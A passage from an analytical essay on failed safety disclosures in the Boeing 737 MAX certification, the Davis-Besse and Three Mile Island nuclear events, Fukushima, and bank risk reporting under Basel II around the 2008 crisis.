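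The FAA received an analysis of the stabilizer system in November 2016. It had originally kept the right to approve the analysis itself, but in December it accepted the analysis and delegated final approval to Boeing. An FAA engineer who recommended delegation told the inspector general that he had not known about the increase in MCAS's power. In January 2017 the FAA stamped a second relevant analysis "rejected" because it needed corrections, and at the same time delegated approval of that analysis to Boeing as well.

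The FAA's test pilots knew about the stronger MCAS because they had flown with it, but the certification engineers and the official who approved the manual did not know about it. The inspector general blamed poor communication between Boeing and the FAA and within the FAA. Several FAA engineers said they first received a full account of MCAS in January 2019, more than two months after the first crash.

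The answer to the first of the six questions is partly "no", because the duty to report didn't cover the internal test results and hazard assessments. Where Boeing did report, the third and fourth questions are hard to separate, because a misleading label and scattered documents both made it harder for the FAA to understand true statements about MCAS.

### The alert that did not work

The MAX also had an alert to tell pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert was a standard feature, but the software linked it to an optional display that most airlines had not bought, so it did not work on more than 80 percent of the aircraft. Boeing had tested the software in July 2015 without noticing the mistake.

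Boeing discovered the defect in the MAX's alert in August 2017, three months after the aircraft began carrying passengers. It decided to postpone the correction until 2020, when a larger version of the aircraft was due, and an authorized representative agreed. Staff drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A manual that Boeing supplied to the Indonesian airline Lion Air, dated August 16, 2018, still described how the alert should work. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the defect.

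This was a clearer failure to disclose than the MCAS case. The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, later explained that safety rules did not require such an alert, but that Boeing had made it part of the approved design and so had to deliver it in working order. Boeing had about 14 months to tell pilots and the FAA but told them only after the crash, so outside readers had no advance warning.

A working alert might have led mechanics to the faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, which had given false readings on the flight before the crash, but it would not have revealed that MCAS existed.

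### Between the two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to that aircraft. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely.

The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, including disagreements between the airspeed and altitude readings, but left out the unexpected stabilizer movement and the switches that had stopped it. The next crew therefore did not know what had happened or how to fix it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed the following morning, 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had activated more than 20 times. Of all the pilots' reports, a fuller version of this log entry would probably have had the best chance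 of preventing the crash, but it would have given less than a day's warning.

On November 6, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to add instructions to the flight manual telling pilots to follow the procedure for a stabilizer that moves when it should not. Neither document mentioned MCAS. Boeing explained the system in a message to airlines on November 10, after they asked for more information. As late as January 30, 2019, Boeing wrote to the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of pilots' training manuals remained valid.

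The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that an internal FAA analysis from December 3, 2018, predicted as many as 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. If the aircraft flew for thirty years, that would be one crash every two years on average. This was alarming for a single fault, since airliners worldwide were having only one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. It also seemed to leave Boeing time to rewrite the software while the directive protected passengers, but the second crash came 97 days after the analysis.

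The estimate depended heavily on an assumption about pilots. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said at a hearing in December 2019 that the FAA had assumed 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and respond correctly within ten seconds. If only 90 in 100 had done so, ten times as many crews would have failed, and the predicted number of crashes would have been roughly ten times higher. Investigators knew of two crews who had faced the fault, one that crashed and one that recovered with a third pilot's help. Neither had read the directive, so the FAA could reasonably expect later crews to do better, but it had little basis for expecting 99 percent to succeed.

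According to HSToday's summary, the inspector general later found that the FAA had followed its normal process after the crash, but that the process left much to engineers' judgment, the guidance was more than ten years old, and the agency had no numerical data on how pilots react to unusual situations. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes similar criticism from a review that Congress ordered, which found that subjective judgments had replaced data in a calculation that gave very precise results.

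This estimate, made by the regulator's own staff, is the closest thing in the case to a clear warning. The public did not learn of it until the hearing a year later. The FAA understood that MCAS was dangerous and had the power to ground the aircraft, but it judged that the directive was enough, so the process failed at the fifth question.

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. A sensor had failed again, and MCAS activated four times. Other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did on March 13. Articles on the inspector general's review disagree about the reason for the delay. Flying's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* states that senior officials rejected their engineers' advice to ground the fleet at once. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* describes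 the decision as a wait for better flight data, not as overriding a recommendation.

### The reports in NASA's database

Two days after the second crash, The Dallas Morning News reported that American pilots had complained about the MAX months earlier. The newspaper had found the complaints in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary, confidential system for reporting close calls. The reporter, Cary Aspinwall, told NPR in *Pilots Voiced Concerns To Federal Database About Boeing 737 Max 8 Jets* that there were five complaints, all from the month after the Lion Air crash.

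Anyone can read the published reports, including the FAA, Boeing and rival airlines. The reports don't identify the pilot, the airline or the place, so an outside reader can't match one to flight recorder data or ask the pilot for details. Aspinwall also did not know how long a report takes to appear in the database, so others may not have been able to read a warning on the day the pilot filed it.

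Koenig and Sisak, in *Pilots reported issues with new 737s, but are they relevant?*, describe two reports that at first sound like the crashes. In one, a captain had just switched on the autopilot when the co-pilot called out that they were descending, and an automatic voice warned, "Don't sink!" The captain switched the autopilot off and the aircraft climbed. The captain guessed that a brief change in airspeed caused by the weather had overwhelmed the automation. The captain also mentioned "the MAX 8 nose-down stuff" in the report, so had evidently heard about Lion Air and was looking for a connection.

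In the other report, a co-pilot described the nose dropping seconds after the crew engaged the autopilot. The aircraft descended at 1,200 to 1,500 feet per minute until the captain disconnected it. The crew discussed the incident afterwards but could not explain it.

Neither incident fits MCAS, which works only when the autopilot is off. Switching off the autopilot solved the problem on both flights, but it would have allowed MCAS to act. An investigator who took these reports seriously might have found an autopilot fault or a mistake in its settings, but the reports could not have led anyone to MCAS's single sensor. They became famous because the nose went down, as it did in the crashes, and a reader who already knew about the crashes could easily mistake that similarity for a warning.

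A third pilot, a captain, came much closer to the real problem, calling the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient" and wondering what else Boeing had not told pilots. According to NPR, a pilot also objected that the FAA's directive did not go far enough, and called the "jury-rigging" needed to fly the aircraft a red flag. A regulator could have read this as evidence that the directive had not given crews a proper understanding of the system. But the captain was reacting to what had become public after the Lion Air crash, did not report any malfunction of MCAS, and knew less about the hazard than the FAA already did.

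The other MAX reports from those weeks were even less relevant. One captain reported that the automatic throttle had not moved to the commanded setting during takeoff and climb. Another was confused by a cockpit switch and its displays, and blamed poor training and worse documentation. A co-pilot felt unprepared on a first flight in the MAX. The last two reports support the complaint that Boeing and the airlines had trained pilots too little. Someone reading all the reports together might have questioned the decision to train pilots without simulator sessions, but would have found nothing that justified grounding the aircraft.

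The lack of MCAS incidents in the database was not reassuring either. After the second crash, the FAA said it knew of no verified MCAS problems in the United States, and the union for United Airlines pilots cited 23,000 hours of trouble-free flying. But a fault that appeared only when a particular sensor failed could easily stay hidden for that long. Before November 2018, pilots who encountered the fault might also have mistaken it for Speed Trim, since their manuals did not mention MCAS.

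### Defences, prosecution and new rules

Boeing says in its defence that it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name, and sometimes described it as new. The House committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the system's existence. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said the company left MCAS out of the manual to avoid giving pilots more information than they could use. Short manuals have real merit, but the minutes from 2013 show Boeing employees were also worried about cost and certification.

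The FAA's defenders point out that it followed its procedures. The Republican committee members Graves and Graves argued in *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737* that the FAA had relied on assumptions that turned out to need reassessment. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* also concludes that both Boeing and the FAA followed the established process. The House Transportation Committee's staff disputed that the design itself was compliant, arguing in the *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) that relying on one sensor violated an FAA requirement.

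The evidence on procedure mostly supports the defenders, but it is a weak defence of the process because manufacturers could decide how closely the FAA examined their changes. According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, the FAA relied on manufacturers to say which changes were significant. Boeing did not list MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it.

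In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and the Justice Department deferred prosecution. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner, the only person prosecutors charged. In 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The department settled without a prosecution in 2025, and the judge dismissed the case that November.

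Congress changed the disclosure rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, including the ways it can fail. This covers a system like MCAS, whatever the manufacturer calls it. When the FAA recertified the MAX in November 2020, it made the decisions on the redesign itself and required Boeing to submit a document showing how all the changes affected the speed trim system.

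Other reforms took longer. A special committee had recommended that aircraft manufacturers run safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and controlling hazards (FAA 2022). The FAA made them mandatory in 2024. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as still open. One is to update the Changed Product Rule to deal with new technology in old designs. The other is to require the FAA group that let Boeing take MCAS out of the manual to document its approvals formally.

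## Nuclear event reports that did not reach the people who needed them

The Lion Air captain who survived the first MCAS failure left the remedy out of the maintenance log, and the crew that flew the plane the next morning crashed without it. Forty years earlier, a lesson from one American nuclear plant similarly failed to reach the operators of another. On September 24, 1977, a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a new nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut off the emergency cooling, but found the fault in time. Eighteen months later, on March 28, 1979, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake after the same kind of failure, and about half of their reactor's core melted.

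### One misleading gauge

Babcock and Wilcox (B&W) designed both reactors. Water carries heat away from the core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer holds a cushion of steam above some of this water. The operators had no gauge for the water level around the core, so they used the level in the pressurizer to judge whether the system was full. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure gets too high, and should then close.

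Denton (1980), head of reactor regulation at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sent a member of the public a minute-by-minute draft account of the Davis-Besse event. The reactor was running at 9 percent power when a false signal interrupted the flow of water that removes its heat. The pressure rose and the relief valve opened as designed, but a relay was missing from its control circuit and the valve stuck open. After about three minutes, the pressure had dropped enough that emergency pumps started forcing water into the reactor. At six minutes, the operators stopped the pumps because the pressurizer level was back to normal and rising.

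A minute or two later, the water in the cooling system began to boil. Steam takes up more room than water, so it pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level went off the top of the scale while the reactor was still losing water through the valve. The operators had followed an emergency procedure that required them to control the pumps by the pressurizer level. Another procedure required them to keep the pressure high enough to prevent boiling. After about 22 minutes, an alarm for high pressure in the containment building made one operator realize that the system was leaking, and he stopped the leak by shutting a second valve.

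At Three Mile Island the operators took more than two hours to do the same. Their reactor had been running near full power, and its core was producing far more heat than Davis-Besse's. People nearby received only a low average dose of radiation, but the accident destroyed the reactor. Rogovin and Frampton concluded in *Three Mile Island*, the report of the NRC's own inquiry, that Davis-Besse would very likely have suffered as badly without its low power, its short operating history and the quick discovery of the leak.

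### What the regulator received

The NRC's Chicago office heard about the Davis-Besse event by telephone at 8:45 the next morning. It sent an inspector on Monday, and a team from headquarters visited that Friday. Toledo Edison, the plant's owner, also filed a formal event report and added its analyses in November. So the duty to report covered the event, and the company reported it promptly.

Within a month, NRC staff had the key facts. Leon Engle, who managed the plant's licence, plotted data showing that steam had driven the level up. Gerald Mazetis, who led the headquarters team, wrote by hand that the coolant had reached boiling point and that the operators had stopped the pumps when they saw the level rising. He then drafted a note, dated October 20, 1977, saying that the utility should explain this decision. Under the strict rule for dating a warning, this was 524 days before the Three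 Mile Island accident.

The note went from the NRC's reactor office to its inspection office, where the addressee later could not remember receiving it. Rogovin and Frampton's staff found no copy in Chicago, and the inspectors there had never seen one. Thomas Tambling, the inspector in charge, believed the operators had been right to stop the pumps. He also saw no lesson for other B&W plants, because their relief valves came from a different manufacturer and the missing relay was a local fault. His colleague Terry Harpster worried that the operators had relied entirely on one gauge, but he didn't raise this because the investigation was mainly about equipment. The final inspection report recorded no violations.

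Rogovin and Frampton blamed this fragmented review for the failure to see what the event meant. Every group concentrated on the hardware and thought little about what would have happened at full power or if the operators had taken longer. But Jesse Ebersole, who sat on an expert committee that advised the NRC, asked at two briefings that autumn about the same event at full power. Karl Seyfrit, of the inspection office, answered that it was unlikely. The fourth of the six questions is whether a recipient understood the report. Several people at the NRC understood parts of it, but none of them both saw the danger and had the job of warning other plants.

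The NRC was also receiving a lot of reports. Congress's auditors, the GAO, counted about 3,000 from power plants in 1977, when 69 plants had operating licences. The GAO's *Reporting Unscheduled Events at Commercial Nuclear Facilities* appeared on January 26, 1979, 61 days before the Three Mile Island accident. Three headquarters offices and five regional offices were supposed to look for wider safety problems in the plants' reports, but the NRC had not defined how, and the offices left that to individual staff members. Until February 1978 the agency could not be sure it was receiving and distributing every report. The GAO described the weakness accurately, but its main example was leaking shock absorbers on pipes, and its findings did not point to the pressurizer.

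### What the reactor's maker knew

B&W's engineers got further than the NRC. Joseph Kelly, whom the company had sent to Davis-Besse, briefed his colleagues in Lynchburg, Virginia. Bert Dunn, who ran the analysis of emergency cooling, realized that the operators had stopped the pumps too early. After operators at the plant interfered with the pumps again in October, Kelly wrote to seven managers on November 1, 1977, and proposed instructions on when operators could safely stop the pumps.

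Kelly received one reply, from Frank Walters of the customer service group, who had only skimmed the site report and thought that Kelly was criticizing a later moment in the event, when stopping the pumps had been correct. Walters also feared that operators who left the pumps running would fill the pressurizer completely with water and damage its safety valves, which was a reasonable engineering concern but did not address the problem Kelly had raised.

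Dunn tried next, in a memo to James Taylor, the licensing manager, on February 9, 1978. He wrote that if the same event had happened at full power in a reactor with a longer operating history, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, with possible damage to the fuel. A week later, he proposed a rule for operators, after a colleague of Walters had helped him simplify the wording. Unless the low-pressure pumps had taken over, operators should keep the emergency pumps on for a minimum time, and then until the water was at least 50°F below its boiling point. Dunn and Kelly believed that the company then sent this advice to the utilities.

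Walters still worried about overfilling, and in August 1978 his manager, Hallman, asked Bruce Karrasch's group to decide how operators should use the pumps. Karrasch noticed only two narrow questions about overfilling and did not read Dunn's attached memos. Early in 1979 he answered with something like "I don't think there is a problem." Hallman later realized that this could mean either that the new advice was safe to send or that nobody needed it. He tried to reach Karrasch again but had not succeeded by the time of the accident, and the advice had not gone out. Nobody had told Kelly, who worked for Karrasch, about the exchange.

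Two outsiders also came close to exposing the problem. Carl Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), had studied small leaks in B&W reactors and gave a handwritten draft to his close friend Ebersole. In November 1977 Ebersole used it to write questions about Pebble Springs, a plant planned for Oregon, including one about how an operator would interpret the level in the pressurizer. The NRC's staff passed the questions to the utility, which passed them to B&W, where Dunn himself prepared the answer. He wrote about three pages on why the core would stay covered but did not mention the pressurizer. He later testified that he had not connected the question with his own concern about Davis-Besse.

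Ebersole noticed the omission and raised the matter again at a committee meeting. Someone suggested that operators would learn about it in training. Ebersole objected that the training simulator would not reproduce such an event accurately, nobody disagreed, and the committee moved on.

A similar event had already happened in 1974 at a Westinghouse reactor in Beznau, Switzerland. The crew closed the valve within two or three minutes. Westinghouse didn't send its analysis to the American regulator at the time, because the plant had behaved as expected.

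### The defect-reporting rule

B&W had a legal duty to report defects as well as good reason to warn its customers. Under a federal rule, 10 CFR Part 21, a supplier must have procedures for evaluating possible defects and for informing a responsible officer of real ones, who must then notify the NRC. Ward and Wilber (1980), in *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21*, explain that the process started only if an employee filed a form called a preliminary safety concern. Employees filed about 20 a year before the accident, and about one in five proved reportable.

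Dunn testified that he had been ready to make a formal filing but held back because he thought his memos had worked. The filing would have gone to a dozen units of the company for comment and required a written evaluation, so Walters's misunderstanding would have been much more likely to come to light.

The NRC's *Notice of Noncompliance* (1980), issued a year after the accident, charged B&W with four failures. The company had not treated the inadequate instructions to operators as a defect, and it had not put Michelson's report through its procedures after TVA sent a copy in April 1978. The other two charges concerned safety analyses of small leaks that the company had never done. The penalty would have been $575,000, at $5,000 a day for 115 days, but the law capped fines at $25,000 in any 30 days, so the NRC proposed $100,000.

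In December 1978 a B&W engineer, Lucius Cartin, suggested in a memo that the company conceal from both the NRC and Toledo Edison that analyses were missing. He and his colleagues told Ward and Wilber that they saw no danger and feared that the NRC would overreact to a technicality by demanding the work at once or shutting plants down. Rogovin and Frampton found no sign that anyone had deliberately suppressed Kelly's and Dunn's separate warnings, and blamed bad communication and management for that failure.

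### What earlier circulation would have changed

In July 1979 John Ahearne, one of the NRC's commissioners, asked the staff to what extent the information in B&W's files could have prevented the accident. Denton (1980), in *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, replied that with that information the NRC would have told other plants and required their procedures to warn against stopping the pumps early. He thought a year was enough time to do this, and that operators could then have avoided the accident's consequences "to a large extent". He called the answer highly subjective and acknowledged that his staff had paid little attention to operating procedures before 1979. He also thought Dunn's memos would not have prevented the crew's other errors, such as leaving the backup water supply shut off.

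Denton answered that the NRC would have given high priority to a formal notice from B&W or a utility, and much less to the same facts from anyone else. Earlier drafts in the same file state that without backing from B&W or a utility, the NRC would not have moved fast enough. But in the final version, Denton wrote that clear information from any source, a year ahead, would probably have been enough.

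The drafts fit the record better. By early 1978 the NRC's staff had Mazetis's observations, Ebersole's questions and a copy of Michelson's draft. One reviewer, Sanford Israel, acted on them by preparing a note in January 1978 that urged colleagues to check that operators had proper instructions for stopping the pumps. The note applied only to future plants. But none of these documents was as explicit as Dunn's memo about what would happen at full power. Denton's estimate is plausible for a formal defect notice with Dunn's memo attached, but doubtful for anything weaker.

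### Standard reports and a measure of danger

The NRC set up an office to analyse operating data and made Michelson its first director. In 1983 it adopted a standard licensee event report under 10 CFR 50.73. The current text, eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, gives a plant 60 days after discovering an event to file a report. A companion rule requires immediate notice of urgent events. According to the NRC, the two rules support emergency response and help share operating experience with other plants.

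Since 1979 the agency has also run a programme to identify precursors, events that go part of the way towards an accident. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that staff screen every event report and analyse the more serious ones with computer models of the plant. For an event that upsets the plant, such as a sudden shutdown, they calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the core would have been damaged given what had already gone wrong. When equipment was out of order but nothing else happened, they calculate how much the probability of core damage rose during that period.

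To estimate how likely an event was to lead to core damage, the analyst treats what failed as certain and everything else as still a matter of chance. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The core will be damaged only if the second generator also fails (1 chance in 50), a steam-driven pump fails (1 in 100) and the crew cannot restore power in time (1 in 10). Multiplying these gives a probability of 1 in 50,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the first generator had not failed, its own 1 in 50 chance of failure would also be included, and the probability would be 4 × 10⁻⁷. These numbers are invented. Real models use the same method but add up many such paths and allow for a single cause that disables both generators.

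An event normally counts as a precursor if the probability is at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. The NRC calls a precursor important at 10⁻⁴ or above and significant at 10⁻³ or above, and it includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress. The threshold for shutdowns and similar upsets is higher at some plants, because even a fairly ordinary loss of cooling water would put the probability above one in a million there.

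Two events from 2024 show the effect of this adjustment. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, gives a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶ for a loss of outside power at South Texas 1, which counted as a precursor. A transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana had a higher probability, 6 × 10⁻⁶, but did not count because that plant's threshold was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. A reader who counted only precursors would rank the two events in the wrong order.

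### What the programme has caught

Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts screened out 141, examined the other 24 and classed nine as precursors. They identified a tenth precursor, a generator failure at Waterford, from an inspection finding because the plant had filed no event report about it.

From 2015 to 2024 the programme identified 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since it began. Two of these, both losses of outside power, made up about 65 percent of the total risk. The analysts also found that failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors in the last three years of the period, a pattern no single plant could have seen in its own records. This equalled the highest three-year count in the programme's history, although Hunter found no statistically significant trend over the decade.

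None of the 74 events led to core damage, but that does not make them false alarms, because an event with a 4 × 10⁻⁶ probability of core damage should end without it 249,999 times out of 250,000. The programme is useful because it ranks events that look alike afterwards because nothing happened. It is harder to show that the ranking has prevented an accident, since the NRC and the plants would have repaired most of these faults anyway.

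The programme also cannot score a fault that nobody has found, and Davis-Besse supplied the clearest example in 2002.

### The corroded reactor head

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the pressure. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water.

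The acid had come through cracks in the nozzles where control rods enter the vessel. The NRC knew such cracks were possible because another plant had found them, and in August 2001 it asked operators of similar reactors about their inspections. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* reports that the NRC's staff prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse down by December 31, but then accepted a compromise that let the plant run until February 16, 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made this decision largely to spare the company expense, but the NRC's chairman disagreed.

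Signs of the leak had accumulated for years. From 1999, rust clogged the filters of the radiation monitors so quickly that staff changed them about every other day. NRC inspectors knew about the clogging but didn't connect it with the reactor. During refuelling in 2000, plant staff photographed red-brown deposits on the reactor lid. Yet in autumn 2001 the owner, FirstEnergy, gave the NRC a misleadingly good account of its past inspections. In 2006 the company conceded that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency, and agreed to pay $28 million.

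FirstEnergy said its staff had expected cracks to appear at older plants first, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC replied that the company had acted as if cracking could not happen at all. Both accounts describe how engineers missed the danger, but they don't excuse the false statements.

The case failed at the third question, because the company did not report truthfully, and arguably at the fifth, because the NRC drafted a shutdown order without the missing facts and then withdrew it. Six more weeks of operation added to the risk, though the corrosion had gone on for years. The NRC correctly classed the plant's condition as a significant precursor, but only after workers had found the hole by accident during a repair.

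### Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, announced in August 2002 that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had apparently falsified inspection records in 29 cases at three plants, including Fukushima Daiichi. Many of the cases concerned cracks in components around the reactor core. An inspector who had worked for a contractor had written to the government two years earlier, and officials had given his name to TEPCO. The company's leaders resigned, and by April 2003 it had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

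The scandal gave the regulator strong grounds to stop relying on TEPCO to volunteer bad news. It was not a warning of the March 2011 disaster, because it had nothing to do with tsunamis.

TEPCO's engineers calculated in 2008 that a large earthquake off the coast could cause a tsunami as high as 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. The company had prepared the plant for a tsunami of less than six metres, and the main buildings stood on ground ten metres above the sea. In July 2008 an executive, Sakae Muto, decided to ask a civil engineering society to study the calculation method before the company built any defences. The regulator had told operators in 2006 to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, which also covered tsunamis, but TEPCO had not filed its final report for Daiichi by 2011.

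In 2009 TEPCO told the regulator about a lower estimate of roughly nine metres, based on an earthquake in 869. A wave of that height would have flooded the seawater pumps but not the main buildings. TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre figure on March 7, 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres flooded the plant and knocked out most of its emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

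The 2008 calculation was less certain than its close match with the actual wave suggests. It relied on a government panel's view that a great earthquake could strike anywhere along the offshore trench, which some seismologists disputed. In 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives, including Muto, because it did not accept that they could have foreseen such a tsunami. The same court had ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable, reasoning that a sea wall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual wave, which was larger overall and came from a different direction.

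That argument applies less well to other defences. TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors or put spare generators on higher ground without knowing where the wave would come from, and it had more than two and a half years to do so. One air-cooled generator at the plant stood higher than the others. It kept running after the tsunami and powered the cooling for reactors 5 and 6, which did not melt down.

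## Bank risk figures that markets could read in 2008 and 2023

TEPCO gave its tsunami estimate to a single regulator, four days before the tsunami struck. Banking regulators had already begun trying a different approach, in which banks publish their risk figures so that anyone who lends to them can react. When the financial crisis began in 2007, few banks had published reports under the new approach. In March 2023, an American bank failed two weeks after its annual report showed an unrealized loss almost as large as its equity.

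### The third pillar

The Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from the main financial centres, sets international standards for bank capital. Its second set of rules, Basel II (2004), has three parts, called pillars. The first sets minimum capital, the second covers supervisors' reviews of each bank, and the third covers disclosure. Under the first pillar, large banks could calculate their capital requirements with their own models. In its draft of the rules, *The New Basel Capital Accord* (2003), the committee argued that this discretion made disclosure particularly important.

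According to *Disclosure as a Supervisory Tool* (Lopez, 2003), banks would have to publish how much capital they held and in what form, their overdue loans, and a breakdown of their lending by type, region, industry and time to repayment. A bank that used its own models would have to give their main inputs, such as the probability that borrowers would default, and compare past predictions with actual losses. Banks would also have to show how a rise or fall in interest rates would affect their earnings.

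The committee hoped that these figures would make banks more careful by raising borrowing costs for those that took more risk. Suppose a bank borrows $10 billion at 5 percent and then doubles its lending to property developers. Its lenders see this in the next report and ask for 5.5 percent, which costs the bank another $50 million a year. Managers who expect that reaction may decide against the property loans. Supervisors could also look more closely at any bank whose borrowing costs were rising.

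The Bank of England's *Banks' disclosure and financial stability* lists four conditions for market discipline to work: investors need enough information, the ability to process it, the power to discipline a bank, and an incentive to use that power. The third pillar supplied only the information, and it had gaps. Banks decided which facts were important enough to include, and no outside auditor had to check them. The draft's list of key risks covered bad loans, market prices, interest rates and operational failures, but omitted the risk that a bank's own lenders might stop lending to it.

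### Few reports existed by August 2007

Cornford (2008), in *Introduction of Basel 2*, collected the dates on which countries had started or planned to start applying the new rules:

| Country or area | Start of Basel II |
|---|---|
| European Union | Start of 2007 for simpler methods, start of 2008 for advanced ones |
| Switzerland, Norway, Hong Kong | First quarter of 2007 or 2008 |
| Japan | Second quarter of 2007 |
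| Canada, South Korea | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Australia, New Zealand | First quarter of 2008 |
| United States | From the second quarter of 2008, compulsory only for the largest banks |

In a 2006 survey that Cornford reports, 82 countries outside the Basel Committee planned to adopt Basel II. His regional percentages imply that about 35 of them meant to have its disclosure rules, the third pillar, in place by 2007. But according to *Pillars II and III stalled in global Basel II implementation*, a follow-up survey in 2008 found many regulators putting off the second and third pillars.

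Even where the rules had taken effect, the first reports came later. *Assessment of banks' Pillar 3 disclosures* (2009), by the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), reviewed 25 large international banks, 20 of them based in the European Union. For most of them, 2008 was the first year of reporting, and they published between March and May 2009, at least five months after Lehman's bankruptcy. CEBS left out American banks because the United States had not yet implemented Basel II.

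The crisis therefore provides little evidence about whether the third pillar rule itself worked, but much more about the theory behind it, because banks already published accounts and investors already traded their debt every day.

### Northern Rock's strong capital and weak funding

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender with assets of about £113 billion, had not yet published a Pillar 3 report when it got into trouble. But it had just started using the new capital rules, and its figures looked excellent.

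Under the capital rules, banks multiply each asset by a risk weight and must hold capital equal to 8 percent of the result. Under the old rules a typical mortgage had a weight of 50 percent, so £100 of mortgages required £4 of capital. In June 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the British regulator, allowed Northern Rock to use its own models. These cut the weight to about 15 percent and the capital requirement to about £1.20. In July the bank reported that it had more capital than it needed and raised its interim dividend by 30 percent.

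The model's result was defensible as an estimate of how many borrowers would default, since few of them were behind on their payments. But it did not measure whether the bank could keep borrowing. Savers' deposits supplied less than a quarter of Northern Rock's funds. Most of the rest came from professional investors, who regularly bought bonds backed by its mortgages. They stopped buying after August 9. On September 14 the Bank of England announced emergency support, and savers queued outside the branches to withdraw their money. That same day the FSA judged the bank to be solvent, with more capital than the rules required and a good loan book. The government guaranteed the deposits three days later and nationalized the bank in February 2008.

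Anyone could have found the funding mix in Northern Rock's accounts. Its shares had been falling since February 2007, and in June the bank warned that rising interest rates would reduce its profit. But a complete, timely Pillar 3 report would mostly have highlighted the bank's capital, and the draft's list of key risks omitted the weakness that brought it down.

### What prices showed before the crisis

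If market discipline had worked, the cost of bank debt should have risen as banks took on more mortgage risk. Min (2015) assembled the evidence in *Understanding the Failures of Market Discipline* and found almost no sign of this before July 2007.

One study he reports, by Lee, Miller and Yeager, compared the yields on banks' subordinated debt from 2002 to 2007 with the banks' bad loans, leverage and property investments. Holders of subordinated debt are repaid only after other creditors, so they have good reason to be watchful. They rewarded banks that performed well but did not demand higher yields from banks that took more risk.

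The FSA examined credit default swaps on 16 large American and European financial firms. The seller of such a swap pays the buyer if the firm defaults, so the price is close to a direct estimate of the risk of default. The prices gave no forewarning and, if anything, implied that risk was historically low. Stephanou's *Rethinking market discipline in banking* used case studies of American firms. According to Min, its main price measures showed no elevated risk until August 2007 or later. Min's charts for Citigroup and the investment bank Merrill Lynch, which run from 2004 to late 2008, show the same delay in swaps and bonds.

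Banks did no better at judging one another. A standard measure of their trust in each other is the gap between LIBOR, the rate they reported they could borrow at from other banks, and the rate traders expected on nearly riskless overnight loans. For three-month loans, the gap stayed at around a tenth of a percentage point until August 2007, then jumped. Banks later turned out to have manipulated LIBOR, but Min notes that it moved closely with other measures of their borrowing costs.

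Indices of subprime mortgage securities were a partial exception. Those for securities rated BBB, which took losses before securities rated AAA, started falling in the first months of 2007, so some investors had clearly seen that borrowers were in trouble. An index of AAA securities issued in the first half of 2006 still traded close to its full value of 100 in June 2007, but had fallen to 69 a year later. Two large subprime lenders, Ownit and New Century, had collapsed by April 2007. Such lenders sold their loans to firms like Merrill Lynch, Lehman and Citigroup, yet the price of insuring those firms' debt hardly changed.

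### Why the prices stayed calm

The explanation most favourable to disclosure is that investors lacked the facts. This was true at Citigroup, which left most of its subprime exposure out of the figures it gave investors. It fits less well with the calm across 16 firms and in the interbank lending market, where the lenders were banks themselves and knew the business.

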